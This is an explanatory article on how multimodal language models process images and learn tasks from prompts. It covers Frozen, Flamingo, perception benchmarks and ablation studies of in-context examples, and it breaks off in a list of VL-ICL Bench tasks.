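# How multimodal language models adapt to new tasks without retraining, and how expert knowledge can improve what they see

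## How multimodal models read images and prompts

A multimodal large language model takes images, and sometimes video or sound, as input alongside text, and answers in text. People use such models to describe photographs, read charts and receipts, and answer questions about medical scans. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Users can often get useful answers on an unfamiliar task, such as sorting photographs of beetles by species, without further training by describing the task in the prompt or adding a few solved examples.

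The answers still depend on visual perception, which means correctly identifying the objects in the image, their number, position and shape, and any text. A model can follow an instruction correctly and still miscount. Researchers adapting these models therefore have to ask how much a prompt can do, and whether specialist knowledge improves perception itself or only the later reasoning and wording.

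### From photograph to answer

Most current models have a vision encoder, a small connecting network and a language model. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes this design for Qwen3-VL, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

A photograph of a library illustrates what each part does. It appears in *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), where the AI company Elorian presents questions that people answer without much thought. The photograph shows a long run of shelves holding bound law journals, and the question is "Would two more white books fit on this shelf?" They would fit in the existing gaps.

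The vision encoder divides the photograph into small square patches and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers that records what the patch and its surroundings look like. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the original version of a design called DeepStack produces 576 vectors from a view 336 pixels across. These form a 24 by 24 grid in which each vector stands for a square 14 pixels wide, so a narrow gap between two books may not fill even one square. To capture finer detail, DeepStack adds crops from an enlarged copy of the image, each of which produces another 576 vectors.

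Encoders usually begin training before they are attached to a language model. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL, the predecessor of Qwen3-VL, had a first training stage in the style of CLIP, an earlier model that learned to match pictures with their captions. Captions seldom mention details such as gaps on shelves, and some researchers argue that encoders lose this kind of information.

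The connecting network, also called a projection layer, projector or merger, then converts the encoder's vectors into the form the language model uses for words. In Qwen3-VL it also compresses each two-by-two block of vectors into one. A language model works in tokens, which are ordinarily words or parts of words. The converted vectors serve as image tokens and go into the prompt with the text tokens. The language model receives a single sequence, with some hundreds of tokens for the shelf followed by about a dozen for the question.

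The sequence then passes through the language model's layers, where attention moves information between tokens. For each token, the model computes a weight for that token and every earlier one, so later tokens cannot affect earlier ones. The weights add up to one and determine how much each of these tokens contributes to the token's updated vector. If the photograph comes before the question, the words "white books" can draw on the image tokens, but the image tokens' vectors are the same whatever the user asks. A solved example near the start of a prompt can likewise influence how the model processes everything after it, including a later image.

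After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats until the answer is complete. Elorian reports that Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Astra each tried the library shelf question three times, and all nine answers were that the books would not fit.

Researchers can check which route visual information takes through a model by setting chosen attention weights to zero, a method called attention knockout. *What's in the Image?* (2024) reports that a model still reached an F1 score of 0.4 when its answer tokens could not draw on the image but its question tokens could. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both omissions and false additions. When the question tokens were cut off from the image instead, the model failed completely, so the question tokens in that model carried much of the visual information forward.

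The effect of cutting a link between tokens also depends on the layer. In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024), cutting the link from an object's own image tokens to the final token did noticeable harm in the middle and late layers, while the rest of the image mattered more in the early ones. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) measures how far an answer depends on the image by how much accuracy changes when such a link is cut. However, *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that the damage from cutting a link does not establish that the model uses that link in normal operation.

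### Ways of adapting a model

The table runs from the method that changes least to the one that changes most.

| Method | What changes | Original weights | Labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | The wording of the prompt | Unchanged | None |
| Demonstrations | Solved examples join the prompt | Unchanged | A few |
| Automatically revised prompt | A program rewrites the prompt and keeps the versions that score better | Unchanged | Usually a set to score against |
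| Outside tools | The model can use the output of other programs | Unchanged, unless developers also train it to use the tools | None for the model, though the tool may have needed many |
| Added modules | New network parts, with weights of their own | Fixed, or trained along with the new parts | Usually many |
| Fine-tuning | The model's own weights | Changed | Usually many |

For the beetles, an instruction might explain that one species has clubbed antennae and another has straight ones. Researchers call this zero-shot use because the prompt contains no solved examples. Demonstrations would add a handful of photographs, each with the question and the correct species name. If the model then does better, the improvement counts as in-context learning, and it lasts only as long as the examples stay in the prompt. At 576 tokens per image, ten example photographs add 5,760 tokens to the prompt.

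In automatic revision, a program, often another language model, tries many versions of the prompt's wording. A model with tools might use one to enlarge a crop of the antennae or run a beetle detector, then receive the result as further input. All four methods can work with an unchanged model, which papers usually call "frozen".

Added modules are hard to classify because a developer can leave every original weight unchanged and still train a large new component. Flamingo, an early model that could be given image tasks in its prompt, has newly trained layers inserted into a fixed language model. It is accurate to call that language model frozen, even though the new layers took a good deal of training. Fine-tuning changes the original weights by continuing to train the model itself, either on correct answers or by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well.

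Adapting a model without retraining can still require labelled data. Somebody who knew beetles had to name the species in each demonstration, and a program that revises prompts may go through far more labelled photographs than the final prompt contains. A model with ten demonstrations has more information than the same model with only an instruction, so a higher score is hardly surprising. It is more informative to ask whether the correct labels raised the score or the examples merely showed the expected form of the answer.

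### People, specialist models and "mixture of experts"

The expertise in this field comes from people and from specialist vision models. An entomologist, for example, knows that two similar species differ in their antennae, and can pass this on as a written rule, labelled photographs or training data. A specialist vision model is a separate network built for one visual job, such as detecting objects, outlining them or reading text. Papers often call these networks "visual experts". *From Structure to Synergy* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of perception methods, describes Eagle, MouSi and MoME, which combine several vision encoders suited to different jobs and merge their output before it reaches the language model.

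These two sources fix different problems. The entomologist's rule identifies the feature that matters, but it adds no visual detail, so it is of little use if the antennae have blurred into a single patch. A detector working on the full-size photograph can supply the missing detail, but it can't identify which detail separates the species unless its training covered beetles. The sources overlap somewhat, since specialist vision models mostly learned from labels that people made.

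"Mixture of experts" usually refers to a way of building a large network in which some layers contain many parallel sub-networks, and a router sends each token to only a few of them to save computation. The largest Qwen3-VL model has 235 billion parameters (roughly, its weights) and uses 22 billion of them for any one token. Nobody assigns these sub-networks a field of expertise, and they are not separate vision models. Papers also use the phrase for sets of specialist vision encoders like those in Eagle, so readers have to check what the "experts" are.

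### Measuring visual perception, and where it stands in late 2026

Researchers measure perception with benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers, but perception is hard to isolate. A wrong answer about a chart might come from misreading a bar or from bad arithmetic, and a right one might be a guess based on the question alone. One remedy is to borrow categories from human testing. *Do You See Me* (2025) takes five from psychology: recognising features such as shape and colour, separating an object from its background, remembering a sequence of images, completing partly hidden shapes, and judging positions. Another remedy is to ask questions so easy for people that little besides perception could go wrong.

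*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) took the second approach, with text questions as well as images. The benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families, each made of an original and three close variants. Of these questions, 316 include an image. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Four people attempted each original without tools, and a family stayed in the benchmark only if at least three of them answered correctly.

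On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. The same five averaged 85.8% on a stricter score, which requires a model to answer all four versions of a question correctly on four tries each, for sixteen correct answers. If a model that is right 97% of the time made its errors independently, it would pass only about 61% of these four-version families. The actual figure is higher because a model's errors tend to fall on the same questions.

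Kelly and colleagues attributed 73% of the wrong answers to errors in visual perception. Misjudging a position, direction or path accounted for 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounting for 23%. More than half of the counting errors were near misses. The 73% calls for some caution because images appear in 58% of the questions, and two small models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, produced about a third of the wrong answers. A language model assigned the causes and people only spot-checked them, although a second model from another company produced a similar figure, 72%.

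The results on reasoning effort are harder to dismiss. Kelly and colleagues varied the amount of "thinking", the text a model generates before answering. Cutting Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low effort lowered its strict score on mathematical and symbolic tasks from 97.5% to 55.1%. Its score on vision tasks went from 69.9% to 66.8%, a difference well within the margin of error. A likely reason is that thinking adds text tokens but leaves the image tokens unchanged, so it cannot restore details the encoder did not pass on.

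People and models find different tasks hard. Across the candidate questions, people did best on vision (84%) and worst on mathematical tasks (76%), whereas the models did better on mathematical tasks (98%) than on vision (83%). The two groups answered different sets of questions, so only the order of the task types is comparable.

These results don't give an error rate for everyday photographs, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and Google's Gemini generated most of the images. Selecting questions this way can change scores considerably. For *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 2,876 visual questions that three people had each answered correctly, removed those a model could answer from the text alone, and then removed those that were too easy for models. GPT-6 Astra, which scored 96.8% on a single try at Humanity's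 First Exam, solved 65.6% of these questions within three tries. It scored highest of the eight models, both overall and on counting, where it scored 27.5%.

Both benchmarks test what is plainly visible in the image. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark with the library shelf, tests what a scene implies and excludes questions that a sharp close-up would settle. People scored 93.1% and GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6%. With the images and videos removed, the model scored 6.6%, so guessing from the text explains very little of its score. Even on these questions, Guo and colleagues traced 53% of failures to perception and only 5% to faulty reasoning from correct facts. In the category that includes the shelf question, most failures came from misjudging size and fit.

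Letting a model manipulate the image narrowed the gap with people but did not close it. *VIALS-AA* (2026), a benchmark from the firm Artificial Analysis, gives models code and image-inspection tools for 161 questions about scientific images. The leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, answered 64% of them correctly on all three attempts. Using the tools more did not reliably improve the answers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per question as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored only one percentage point higher, 60% to 59%.

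## Frozen and Flamingo, the first models to learn image tasks from a prompt

By 2020, large language models such as GPT-3 could learn a new text task from a few examples in the prompt, but they could not process images. Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind wanted to know whether this ability would carry over to images if a language model received them in a form it could already process. Their paper, *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (2021), described a system that could learn image tasks this way to a modest extent. The system was called Frozen because the seven billion weights of its language model never changed.

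### Frozen and the made-up words

Tsimpoukelli and colleagues trained only the vision encoder. It converted each photograph into two vectors the same size as the language model's word vectors, which were placed before the caption in the sequence. They trained the encoder on about three million captioned images. For each image, the language model predicted the caption one token at a time, and they passed the error back through the language model to adjust the encoder without changing the language model's weights. The encoder learned to produce vectors that this particular language model could use much as it used words.

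Each training example contained only one image. A prompt with demonstrations contains several images, each with its own text, so any success with such prompts had to come largely from what the language model had learned from text.

On VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, Frozen answered 29.5% correctly with no demonstrations, 35.7% with one and 38.2% with four. Oscar, a system trained on the benchmark's own data, scored 73.8%. As a control, Tsimpoukelli and colleagues trained a "blind" version of Frozen with every image blacked out, and four demonstrations raised its score from 26.2% to 33.3%. So about seven of the nine points Frozen gained from four demonstrations could be gained without the images, presumably because the examples show the expected form of the answer. The images added 3.3 points with no demonstrations and only 4.9 with four.

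Keeping the language model fixed helped. When caption training also changed the language model's weights, the score with four demonstrations was only 29.2%. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues suggest that this extra training made the model worse at generalising because there was far less caption data than text.

A better test of learning from the prompt used invented names, which the model could learn only from the prompt. The prompt might show a photograph of one kind of object labelled "dax" and one of another kind labelled "blicket", and the model then had to name the object in a new photograph of one of the two kinds. With one photograph of each and a sentence explaining the task, Frozen was right 53.4% of the time, against 50% for guessing. With five different photographs of each, it reached 58.9%. Repeating a single photograph of each did almost as well (58.5%), so there is little sign that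 the model combined different views of an object. With five new names instead of two, the best score was 22.3%, against 20% for guessing.

Using the objects' real names raised Frozen's two-name score to 66%. ANIL, a method that trains specifically for this type of task, reached 84.2% with invented names. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues called Frozen a proof of concept, which is about as much as the scores support.

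### How Flamingo works

DeepMind's next attempt, *Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022), was far larger. It started from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, and a separately trained vision encoder, kept both fixed, and trained new parts to connect them. The complete model has 80 billion parameters, so the new parts alone are larger than Frozen's entire language model.

The vision encoder processes one frame per second of video, so a video produces many more vectors than a photograph. The next component, the Perceiver Resampler, reduces any number of vectors to 64. It has 64 learned vectors, each of which uses attention to collect information from the encoder's output. A long video therefore ends up as 64 vectors, the same number as a photograph.

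In Frozen, as in Qwen3-VL, the image vectors join the text tokens in a single sequence. For Flamingo, Alayrac and colleagues kept the two separate and inserted new layers among the language model's existing ones, one for every seven in the largest model. In these layers, the text tokens draw on the 64 image vectors through cross-attention, which is attention from one set of tokens to another.

Untrained layers in the middle of a working language model would ordinarily disrupt its output, so each new layer has a gate. The model multiplies the layer's output by tanh(α) before adding it to a text token's vector. Training adjusts α separately for each layer, and tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Every α starts at zero, and tanh(0) is 0, so the language model initially behaves exactly as it did without the new layers. Visual information enters as α moves away from zero. In a 3-billion-parameter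 version of Flamingo, removing the gates lowered the overall score from 70.7 to 66.5 and made training unstable.

Each text token also has direct access only to the most recent image before it. In a prompt with 32 demonstrations, the tokens of the final question can attend to the final image and all the earlier text, but they get information about the 32 earlier images only through the text tokens that followed each one. Alayrac and colleagues found that this worked better than giving every token access to all the earlier images. It also let the model handle prompts with 32 images, although its training on web pages had used at most five at a time.

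The training data, all from the web, included about 2.1 billion images paired with text and 27 million short videos with descriptions. Alayrac and colleagues also collected the text and images of some 43 million web pages and kept them in their original order, an arrangement called "interleaved". From each page they took a stretch of 256 tokens with up to five images. A page about wading birds might show a heron with a paragraph about herons, then an egret with a paragraph about egrets. Such a page looks much more like a prompt with demonstrations than a single captioned photograph does.

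### Flamingo against fine-tuned systems

Alayrac and colleagues tested Flamingo on 16 benchmarks, seven of which are in the table, and compared it with the best fine-tuned systems of the time. Their "zero-shot" prompts include two solved examples as text, without the images, so they are not strictly zero-shot.

| Benchmark | Task | Two text-only examples | 4 demonstrations | 32 demonstrations | Best fine-tuned system (training examples) |
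|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | Questions about photographs | 56.3 | 63.1 | 67.6 | 80.2 (444,000) |
| OKVQA | Questions needing outside knowledge | 50.6 | 57.4 | 57.8 | 54.4 (10,000) |
| TextVQA | Questions about text in images | 35.0 | 36.5 | 37.9 | 54.7 (20,000) |
| COCO | Captions | 84.3 | 103.2 | 113.8 | 143.3 (500,000) |
| Flickr30K | Captions | 67.2 | 75.1 | 75.4 | 67.4 (30,000) |
| MSVDQA | Questions about videos | 35.6 | 41.7 | 52.3 | 47.9 (27,000) |
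| iVQA | Questions about videos | 40.7 | 44.1 | 45.3 | 35.4 (6,000) |

(Caption scores measure agreement with captions that people wrote, and can exceed 100.)

With 32 demonstrations, Flamingo beat the best fine-tuned system on six of the 15 benchmarks that had one. The demonstrations explain only part of this result. On three sets of video questions, iVQA, STAR and NextQA, Flamingo was already ahead with text-only examples, so its general training accounts for those wins. On Flickr30K it was only 0.2 points behind before it received any example images. Flamingo needed the demonstrations to win on OKVQA and MSVDQA, but these are among the five benchmarks that Alayrac and colleagues consulted while designing the model, and they acknowledge that scores on those five may be biased.

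Still, demonstrations improved scores on almost every benchmark, often by ten points or more, but the gain on TextVQA was under three points. Examples, like extra thinking, can't restore detail that the encoder missed. When Alayrac and colleagues fine-tuned Flamingo, they also changed the vision encoder to take higher-resolution images, and the scores rose to 57.1 on TextVQA and 82.0 on VQAv2.

To find out which data mattered, Flamingo's developers retrained the 3-billion-parameter version with parts of the training data removed. They averaged its scores on five benchmarks, each expressed as a percentage of the best published result. Removing the web pages caused the largest drop, from 70.7 to 53.4. Most of that drop was in captioning, where the COCO score fell from 86.5 to 54.1, while the VQAv2 score fell by only about three points. Removing the image-text pairs lowered the average to 60.9.

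This is weaker evidence about in-context learning than it looks, because Alayrac and colleagues ran these comparisons only with four demonstrations. A lower score could mean that the model learned less from the examples or that it was worse at the tasks to begin with. *MM1* (2024), a report from Apple, separated these two effects and found that interleaved data mainly helped when the prompt contained examples, whereas captioned images raised zero-shot scores.

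*What do vision-language models see in the context?* (dos Santos, Colombini and Avila, 2025) reports the same pattern in other models. Those trained on interleaved images and text generally wrote better captions with more demonstrations, while those trained on single image-text pairs wrote worse ones. The score of LLaVA v1.5, which was trained on pairs, fell to zero with eight or more demonstrations. The models also differed in other ways, so the type of training data may not explain the whole difference. The same experiments raise doubts about whether the images in demonstrations matter at all.

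Later training can also weaken in-context learning. Dos Santos and colleagues compared the model Idefics2 before and after instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on examples of instructions and good responses. The tuned version did much better without demonstrations but scored about 20 points lower with them. *OmniCorpus* (2024), which introduced a large interleaved dataset, reports that instruction tuning needs to include interleaved samples to preserve in-context learning.

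### Why training might produce this ability

GPT-3 and Chinchilla were trained only to predict the next token of text, and nobody designed that training to teach them to learn from examples. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) looked for the cause of this ability in the training data. They used small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, so they could train many of them and change one property of the data at a time.

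The experiments used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from various alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. A training sequence consisted of eight drawings, each followed by a numeric label, and then a ninth drawing whose label the model had to predict. In the basic set-up, each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could succeed either by memorising every character's label in its weights or by finding a matching drawing earlier in the sequence and copying its label.

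Copying only works if the character has already appeared, and Chan and colleagues varied how often it had appeared. In what they call "bursty" sequences, the ninth character and one other each appeared three times among the first eight, so the model couldn't succeed by choosing the most common label. Ordinary text is bursty in the same sense, since a surname that is rare overall may appear several times on one page.

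They then tested each model on two characters it had never seen, with four drawings of each and the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random. When more of the training sequences had been bursty, models did better on this test but worse at recalling the labels from training. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 had the same effects, because each character came up less often and memorising its label took longer to become useful. In-context learning appeared only when the data had both bursty sequences and many characters. Giving each character several possible labels strengthened it, and so did more variation among the drawings of a character.

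The network's design also mattered. Recurrent networks, an older type that processes a sequence one item at a time, never did better than chance on the same data, even with the same number of layers and parameters.

Large language models can both recall facts and learn from a prompt, but most of these small models could do only one or the other. Chan and colleagues got both abilities in one model by making some characters much more common than others in training. They used a Zipf distribution, in which the xth most common character appears with probability proportional to 1/x^α. All characters are equally common when α is 0, and the most common appears ten times as often as the tenth when α is 1. At α = 1, the model memorised the most common characters and could still learn new ones from the prompt. Word frequencies in natural languages also follow an exponent of about 1, but Chan and colleagues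 call the match a coincidence and expect the best value of α to vary with the training set-up.

These experiments establish cause and effect for the small models because the researchers changed only the data. The test characters were new to the models, which also counts against the view that demonstrations only select an ability the model already has, at least for models like these. The case for large models rests on analogy. Language is also bursty and full of rare words, so it probably has the same effect, but Chan and colleagues did not train any models on text. Their models also learned only one task, labelling a drawing by its resemblance to others, which is very different from inferring from a few examples how to answer questions about a chart.

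In-context learning can also fade as training continues. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) repeated the set-up but trained well past the 500,000 steps at which Chan and colleagues had stopped. The models gradually came to rely on memorised labels instead of in-context learning, even though copying would still have solved the task. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found that the strategy that eventually replaces in-context learning shares some internal mechanisms with it and helps it develop. They also found a set-up in which in-context learning lasts.

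None of this explains how the ability to learn from a prompt carries over from text to images. *Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning* (Huang, Roth and colleagues, 2026) trained two-layer transformers on artificial data with two modalities (types of input, such as text or images), starting with the first alone and then adding the second. Data in the first modality had to be highly varied, with 8,192 classes in the main experiments, but 256 classes in the second were then enough for strong in-context learning.

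The reason seems to be that the model handles the second modality with a mechanism it built for the first. The mechanism involves two attention heads, each a separate attention computation within its layer. A head in the first layer copies information about each example onto the label that follows it. In the second layer, an "induction head" uses the final item to find the label that carries matching information, and the model gives that label as its answer. Disabling the first head cut accuracy from 97% to 20%, and disabling the induction head cut it to 6%.

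Huang and colleagues then looked for the same heads in a real model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and in the text-only model Alibaba built it from. The two rankings largely agreed, with seven of the ten strongest heads of each type in the multimodal model among the top 20 in the text model. On a later version of Frozen's made-up-names test, disabling the top five heads of each type reduced accuracy from 74% to 56%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. That test had only 50 questions, and they describe the link to full-size models as qualitative. But the results agree with Tsimpoukelli and colleagues' conclusion from Frozen that the ability comes from the language model.

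A model can also acquire the ability to learn from examples in a prompt without inheriting it from a separate language model. In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models on text and images together from the start, with no vision encoder. Three demonstrations raised the score of the largest model, which used three billion parameters per token, by 2.43 points on average, but made no difference to the smallest, which used 71 million. For the larger models, the benefit grew during training.

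Demonstrations helped these models most on questions about spatial relations. They made no difference or did harm when the task was reading text or recognising things. Wu and colleagues take this to mean that demonstrations help a model work out the structure of a question more than they help it see fine detail. Lower image resolution could also explain the result. To fit several images into the prompt, they cut the limit on each image from 1,536 tokens to 512 whenever there were demonstrations, and blurrier images would hurt text reading most.

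### From dozens of examples to thousands

Alayrac and colleagues expected in-context learning to work best with a few dozen examples at most, since longer prompts need more computation and Flamingo's scores improved little beyond that. Two years later, some commercial models could accept far longer prompts. Jiang, Irvin and colleagues (2024), in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models*, tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro with up to about 2,000 demonstrations on 14 datasets, including satellite images, skin lesions and photographs of pets. In the classification tasks, the prompt always listed the possible answers.

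Gemini 1.5 Pro improved on nearly all of them. On EuroSAT, where the task is to identify the type of land in a satellite image, accuracy rose from 36% with no examples to 74% with them. On photographs of the retina with four possible diagnoses, it rose from 26%, about the level of guessing, to 55%. These scores are slightly optimistic because they come from whichever number of examples worked best. The exception was predicting whether a drug molecule binds to its target, where both models stayed near 50%, the level of guessing.

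On many datasets, Gemini's gains were roughly log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in the number of examples added about the same number of points (about 21 on EuroSAT). Going from 100 examples to 1,000 therefore helps about as much as going from 10 to 100, but it takes 900 more labelled images instead of 90. On many datasets, a few examples made GPT-4o sharply worse, and it recovered only as more were added.

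Part of the benefit of a long prompt may not come from correct labels. Jiang and colleagues noticed that Gemini did better on some datasets when they put 50 questions in one request, even without demonstrations. They investigated this with photographs of wild animals. Adding 49 unlabelled images of mixed species raised accuracy by 6.5 points, and attaching the model's own guesses as labels raised it by another 5.5. Neither addition contained new facts about the animals, but seeing the range of images probably helped the model judge which answers were plausible. Jiang and colleagues did not run the same breakdown on prompts with correct labels, so it is unclear how much of the improvement from real demonstrations comes from this effect.

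Long prompts were also expensive. At 2024 prices, a question about a skin lesion cost 84 cents with 350 demonstrations and less than half a cent with none. Putting 50 questions in the same request reduced the higher price to about 9 cents per question. Jiang and colleagues did not compare the method with fine-tuning on the same examples, the comparison that someone with 1,000 labelled images would most want. They also couldn't rule out that the two companies had used some of these public datasets in training.

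*MMLongBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) includes a test that makes such prior knowledge less useful. It replaces the names of 50 classes each of cars, foods, scenes and species with numbers, so a model that already recognises a dish still has to learn from the prompt that the dish is, say, number 17. The longest prompts hold about 500 images, or ten per class. The test is close to Frozen's made-up-names test, but with 50 names instead of two. Wang and colleagues tested 46 models on the whole benchmark, which also includes tasks such as searching long documents, and found that both commercial and open-weight models still had considerable difficulty with long prompts.

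In 2024, Jiang and colleagues tested two open-weight models, Llama 3.2-Vision and InternLM-XComposer2.5, and neither improved with demonstrations. Newer open models can improve, as *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) found when it tested Qwen3-VL and others with up to 32 demonstrations.

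## Tests that remove or change the images in the examples

Frozen's blacked-out control suggested early on that examples can raise a score even when the model gets nothing from their images. For instance, an example might pair a photograph of a road sign with the question "What sign is this?" and the answer "Turn left". A model might learn from it what a turn-left sign looks like, or only that answers are short and name traffic instructions, which it could learn without the photograph. Sceptics argue that examples mostly teach answer formats and other patterns in the text, and that the images contribute very little.

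### Removing the images

The road sign comes from Chen, Han and colleagues, in *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Truly Perform Multimodal In-Context Learning?*, who tested OpenFlamingo and IDEFICS, two open-source reproductions of Flamingo. They took ordinary prompts with demonstrations and altered one part at a time. In one version they deleted the example photographs, and in another they replaced them with blank white ones. They also tried keeping each photograph but swapping in an answer that belonged to a different image with the same question, so that the turn-left sign now had the answer "No entry". These are the scores of the nine-billion-parameter IDEFICS with 32 randomly chosen demonstrations:

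| Change to the prompt | VQAv2 (questions about photographs) | OK-VQA (questions needing outside knowledge) | COCO (caption score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 51.9 | 105.6 |
| Example images deleted | 55.3 | 49.0 | 90.7 |
| Example images blank | 55.0 | 50.2 | 96.8 |
| Example answers or captions from other images | 57.0 | 51.0 | 53.4 |
| Example questions replaced at random | 39.5 | 29.5 | – |
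| Example answers replaced with random words | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| The new question's own image deleted | 40.0 | 28.7 | 3.0 |

On VQAv2, removing all 32 example images lowered the score by less than two points, while removing the image the question was about lowered it by 17. OpenFlamingo scored 52.7 with the example images and 53.2 without them.

Swapping in wrong answers of the right type lowered the VQAv2 score by only 0.2 points, which is even harder to reconcile with the idea that models learn from the pairing of image and answer. But when random English words replaced the answers, the score fell to zero, presumably because the model imitated them. The model seems to have relied on the example answers to learn what type of answer to give, but much less on whether they were correct.

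Captioning was different, at least for IDEFICS. Deleting the example images lowered its caption score by 15 points, and using example captions from the wrong images halved it. Replacing the images with blank ones lowered the score less than deleting them, so part of the drop from deletion probably came from the prompt's unusual layout. OpenFlamingo, which has nearly the same design, lost less than a point when its example captions came from the wrong images.

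That shared design might explain some of this. In Flamingo, each text token can attend only to the most recent image, and Chen and colleagues argue that this makes it hard for the model to use the earlier ones. But they also tested Qwen-VL, which has no such restriction, and when it was given four demonstrations, its accuracy was 74% with the example images and 75.6% without them.

*What Makes Multimodal In-Context Learning Work?* (Bertini Baldassini, Shukor and colleagues, 2024) ran similar tests on IDEFICS over a wider range of tasks, with 16 examples in the prompt. On sets of questions about images, removing or randomising the example images lowered scores by 1.2 to 1.5 points on average. Removing the example questions lowered them by 3.5 points, and replacing those questions with random ones lowered them by 9.5. With random questions, the model often answered "no", the most common answer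 in the data.

The pattern did not hold for classification, where examples without images are just a list of class names and were only about half a point better than no examples. In captioning, the example captions alone raised the score by 31 points over zero-shot, and adding their images raised it by another 20. Bertini Baldassini and colleagues conclude that in-context learning with images is mainly driven by text, but this fits their question-answering results much better than their results on the other tasks.

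### A majority vote over similar examples

These tests mostly used randomly chosen examples. A common improvement is to search a labelled collection for the examples most similar to the new question and put those in the prompt. Bertini Baldassini and colleagues measured similarity with CLIP, adding the score for the images to the score for any text. This improved most question-answering scores by 2% to 5% and classification scores by 10% to 50% compared with random examples.

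However, similar examples often have the correct label for the new image. Suppose the new photograph shows an otter, and of the 16 most similar labelled photographs, ten are labelled "otter", four "beaver" and two "seal". A model could answer correctly just by choosing the most common label.

Bertini Baldassini and colleagues built a baseline that does just that. It takes the same 16 examples the model would receive and picks the label with the most votes. Each example's vote is weighted by e^S, where S is its similarity to the new item. The procedure uses neither the language model nor any understanding of the task. In classification, it did about as well as IDEFICS did with the same examples.

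When a tally of labels is as accurate as a nine-billion-parameter model, the model's accuracy is no evidence that it learned anything from the examples beyond which label was most common. A user with a good search system could get the same accuracy without the model. Equal accuracy doesn't prove that the model was counting labels, since two methods can reach the same score in different ways. But when Bertini Baldassini and colleagues made every label equally common in the prompt, both the model and the tally became less accurate, as one would expect if they relied on the same cue.

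Voting can't compose a caption, and the voting baseline did worse than IDEFICS with random examples on captioning and open-ended questions. On these tasks, the evidence suggests that the model copies from its examples instead. Excluding yes-or-no answers, its output exactly matched the last example's answer on 12% of questions. In captioning, it repeated the last example's caption 24% of the time with four examples and 4% of the time with 32. The most similar example normally came last, so the researchers reversed the order to see whether similarity or position was responsible. The model then repeated the last answer less often, but it still favoured later examples over more similar ones.

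### Tasks that need no examples

One reason for these results is that most of the tasks didn't require examples. *Mimicking or Reasoning* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes tasks that are well defined without examples from tasks that are defined only by their examples.

The question "What is this surf trick called?", asked about a photograph of a surfer, is clear without demonstrations. Answering it takes knowledge of surfing, which a few solved questions about buses and road signs do little to supply. But suppose an image shows "2 ? 7" and the task is to give the result. The answer could be 9, 14 or −5 until an example shows that 1 ? 3 = 4, which means the question mark stands for addition. Here the model has to infer the task mapping, the rule linking questions to answers, from the examples because it appears nowhere else in the prompt.

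When examples raise a model's score, the model may only have learned how to word its answers, because many benchmarks count an answer as correct only if it matches the expected wording. *VL-ICL Bench* (Zong, Bohdal and Hospedales, 2024) gives the case of VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs. Some of these questions have no answer, and the expected response to them is "Unanswerable". A model that responds "I don't know" gets no credit until examples show it the expected word. When Zong and colleagues had a language model judge answers and captions by meaning instead, zero-shot scores rose and the benefit of examples almost disappeared.

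Huang and colleagues looked for the same effect using examples from a different dataset with the same type of task. If examples teach a model how to answer questions about images, some of that learning should carry over between datasets, whereas a particular dataset's answer style should not. OpenFlamingo's accuracy rose steadily with more examples from the same dataset, but examples from the other dataset helped little or not at all.

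Their results for newer models also fit this explanation. With the best number of examples (up to eight), Llama 3.2 11B rose from 20% to 44% on OK-VQA, which scores answers by matching their wording. On A-OKVQA, a related set of common-sense questions where a language model judged the answers, it scored 84% with or without examples. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained ten points on OK-VQA and half a point on A-OKVQA. The two sets contain different questions, so this comparison is suggestive but not controlled.

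Huang and colleagues also added step-by-step reasoning to the demonstrations, in case answers alone contained too little to learn from. This made little difference, even when they used reasoning supplied with the dataset or filtered out examples that the model had solved incorrectly. They conclude that current models do not use demonstrations effectively. That goes too far, because the task in every dataset they used was well defined without demonstrations. Their experiments show that examples help little when the task is already clear, but they don't test whether a model could learn a new rule from examples when the task required it.

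### Tasks defined by their examples

Zong and colleagues built their benchmark to test this. VL-ICL Bench has ten tasks, six of which take images as input and require a text answer:

- Made-up names is the test that Tsimpoukelli and colleagues gave Frozen, with two names.
- Counting shows a scene and a property such as a colour or shape, and the answer is the number of objects that have it.
- Unknown operator is the "2 ? 7" task. A second version puts the two numbers in separate images.
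- Boxed text requires the model to copy out the text inside a red rectangle.
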